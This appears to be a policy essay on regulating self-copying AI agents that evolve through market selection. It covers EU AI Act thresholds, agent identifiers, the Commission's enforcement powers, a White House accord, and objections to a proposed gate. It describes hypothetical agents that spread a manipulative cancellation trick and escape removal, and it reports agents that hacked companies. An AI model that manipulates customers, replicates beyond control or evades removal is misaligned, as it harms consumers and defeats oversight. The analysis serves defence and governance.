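European law covers few of those later changes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a general-purpose model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained on 15 trillion word fragments, the threshold would be further training on about 5 trillion. Fine-tuning on 100 million would use a fifty-thousandth of the compute needed to reach it. The marketing firm's agents rewrite their notes without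 any training, so no change to the notes would bring them closer to the limit.

The Commission also exempts many free, open-source models from technical documentation duties, to support research and innovation. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, but weak models will seldom be in that category. An inspector at the marketing firm might therefore have no documents about the model.

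The best remaining places to act are the hosting site and the firm that runs the copies. A site could require uploaders to say where a model came from before listing it. A rule for firms that deploy agents could apply to the marketing firm even if the developer can't reach it. No such firm runs a worm on television boxes, so only network operators and the makers and owners of the boxes could act.

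### Identifiers, registers and lineage records

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each running instance of an AI system could have its own identifier, linked to information such as its record of incidents.

Tying the identifier to the instance rather than the model makes copies easier to track. If the marketing firm's script copies an agent along with its identifier, two agents will soon be trading under the same identifier. A payment company that noticed could infer that somebody had made an unregistered copy. If each copy instead gets a new identifier that also names its parent, an inspector who found the cancel-button trick in one agent could find its descendants and suspend them all.

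By 2026, several companies offered parts of such a system. Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives each agent a public card that lists its provider and skills. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets a company give agents accounts in the same directory as its staff. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets shops check that a request comes from an approved shopping agent. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents, including ways to identify them. The companies built these products to prevent fraud and control access, so a shop can't use them to find out which notes an agent has inherited.

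Hugging Face's lineage records rely on uploaders, who enter the parent model's name themselves and can leave it blank.

The AI Act requires providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database. High-risk uses include law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not ordinary sales. The start date was uncertain when Christoph (2026) wrote *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* in May, because EU institutions were negotiating a delay of the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027.

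Identifiers would do little against agents whose owners want to hide. They would help most if shops, banks and marketplaces refused to deal with agents that lacked one, because those agents would then be unable to sell anything to pay for copies of themselves.

### What the Commission can do

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would achieve little once people had downloaded the weights.

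These powers do reach some weak models. The Commission's guidelines normally treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, and a model with 8 billion parameters can easily exceed that. Its developer must then have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but neither requirement concerns how customers' copies change. The marketing firm isn't the model's provider, so the Commission couldn't use these powers to demand the firm's Friday script.

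The Act's duties to assess and reduce risk apply only to models with systemic risk. The Commission can designate a weaker model if its impact equals that of the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble, mentions models that make copies of themselves. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu), meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer of a weak model could reasonably argue that a danger created by customers' copying is not specific to such capabilities. The Commission could reply that the rule on designation mentions impact separately from capabilities. Until a court decides, the Commission can't be sure that designating a weak model would survive a legal challenge.

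The Act is also poorly suited to gradual change. The European Commission writes in its answers to companies' questions that "in principle, the evolution of an AI system does not have legal implications", although a high-risk system may need a new assessment after a substantial modification.

Two other parts of the Act apply no matter how weak a system is. Since August, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. The Act also bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. That ban applies only when the harm is significant, so it might cover companion characters that keep lonely people talking all night but might not cover a subscription that is hard to cancel. When the Commission was preparing the Act, the estimate was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

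Ordinary consumer law may be more useful against the marketing firm. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a US Federal Trade Commission case that accused it of signing people up for Prime without proper consent and making it hard to cancel. A case like that depends mainly on what customers experienced, whether a designer or a Friday script produced it. But it starts only after many customers have lost money.

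The Commission's first inquiries concern highly capable systems. Its AI Office has been examining OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and formal investigations could open in December 2026, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the companies' testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

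The AI Office also has few people for this work. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even an office of that size couldn't inspect the ranking scripts of thousands of firms, so it would have to rely on reports from marketplaces and cloud providers.

### What the White House accord covers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

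The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether the steps could later become law, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

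The accord doesn't cover weak systems. The marketing firm hasn't signed it, and its small model isn't a frontier model, even if a signatory such as Google or Meta made it. Two of the largest cloud providers, Microsoft and Amazon, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’* (2026).

The minimum standards could still be useful for the signatories' own products. The controls are supposed to cover alignment during deployment as well as training. The companies could therefore repeat behaviour tests as their deployed systems change, although their announced commitments don't require it.

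### Four objections

Nearly every AI product is under market selection, so a rule triggered by selection alone would cover almost all of them, and companies would soon treat it as paperwork. A limit on the number of generations between tests would distinguish between products better. Suppose a bookkeeping app and the marketing firm's agents are both tested for behaviour every quarter. In that time, the app goes through one new version and the agents go through thirteen rounds of copying. A trick that starts in 1% of copies, with variant B's advantage of 1.5, would reach 1.5% after one generation and 66% after thirteen. The limit could allow the app and stop the firm, though both compete for customers. The limit wouldn't help if the test measured the wrong thing, as OpenAI's release tests did when they left out flattery.

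Firms may also redesign their deployments to fall just outside the gate. The table shows some changes the marketing firm could make.

| Redesign | Rule it might avoid | Does the danger remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Split the agents among ten subsidiaries | A limit on the number of copies | Yes |
| Have an employee approve all hundred new copies with one click | An exemption for copies that a person approves | Yes |
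| Put the best earners' notes in a handbook that every agent reads | A definition of inheritance as passing from parent to copy | Yes, and tricks may spread faster |
| Restore every agent's original files each month | A limit on how long changes last | Much less |
| Start every new copy with blank notes | A test for inheritance | Hardly, unless tools or code carry the trick |

A regulator should welcome restored files and blank notes, since a firm that avoids the gate by removing the danger has achieved the gate's purpose. The other three redesigns call for broader definitions. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the reports after people began doing so. A dynamics threshold would need a similar rule for counting related deployments together. It would also need regular revision, because companies will copy whichever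 designs pass most easily.

Imperfect removal of self-replicating agents lets the variants that are hardest to remove survive and multiply, like resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and notes that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. He also thinks somebody will probably release such agents at some point, by accident or on purpose.

Using several methods at once makes survival much less likely. Suppose one copy in a thousand can survive a ban on its accounts and, independently, one in a thousand can survive a security patch. Out of a million copies, the ban alone leaves about 1,000. If those grow back to a million before defenders try the patch, the patch also leaves about 1,000. If defenders use both at the start, about one copy survives. This estimate is too optimistic if a single trait, such as hiding well, protects copies against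 both methods.

Enforcement also takes a lot of coordination. In 2009, security companies and internet registries worked together against Conficker, a worm that generated 250 web addresses a day and checked them for new instructions. They registered the addresses before the worm's creators could, but its creators then released a version that generated 50,000 a day.

A firm that still controls all its agents can avoid the problem by restoring each one from a clean copy, so that no misbehaving agent survives to be copied. The objection is therefore strongest against plans that rely on removing agents after they escape, and it is a good reason to apply the gate earlier.

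The cost to small developers is harder to dismiss, because they would have to pay for checks now, while nobody has yet documented serious harm from selection among deployed agents. Some checks are cheap, though. Suppose an employee of the marketing firm spends an hour a week reading the notes of 20 agents picked at random. At $60 an hour, that costs about $3,100 a year. If each of the firm's thousand agents earns $60 a month, that is about 0.4% of its annual income of $720,000. Once a fifth of the agents have a trick, the weekly sample has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. When only 5% have it, the chance is 64%. A student with five agents could read all their notes in 15 minutes.

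The costs of audits, registration and legal advice don't shrink in the same way for a small operator. The AI Act already lets small companies file simpler technical documents, and the Commission has proposed extending this and other concessions to another 8,250 somewhat larger ones. A dynamics gate could likewise require only records from small operators, and the makers of agent software could build record-keeping into their products so that small firms wouldn't each have to pay for their own. Any exemption should depend on how many copies a firm runs and how it selects them, because two people with a script can run a thousand agents.
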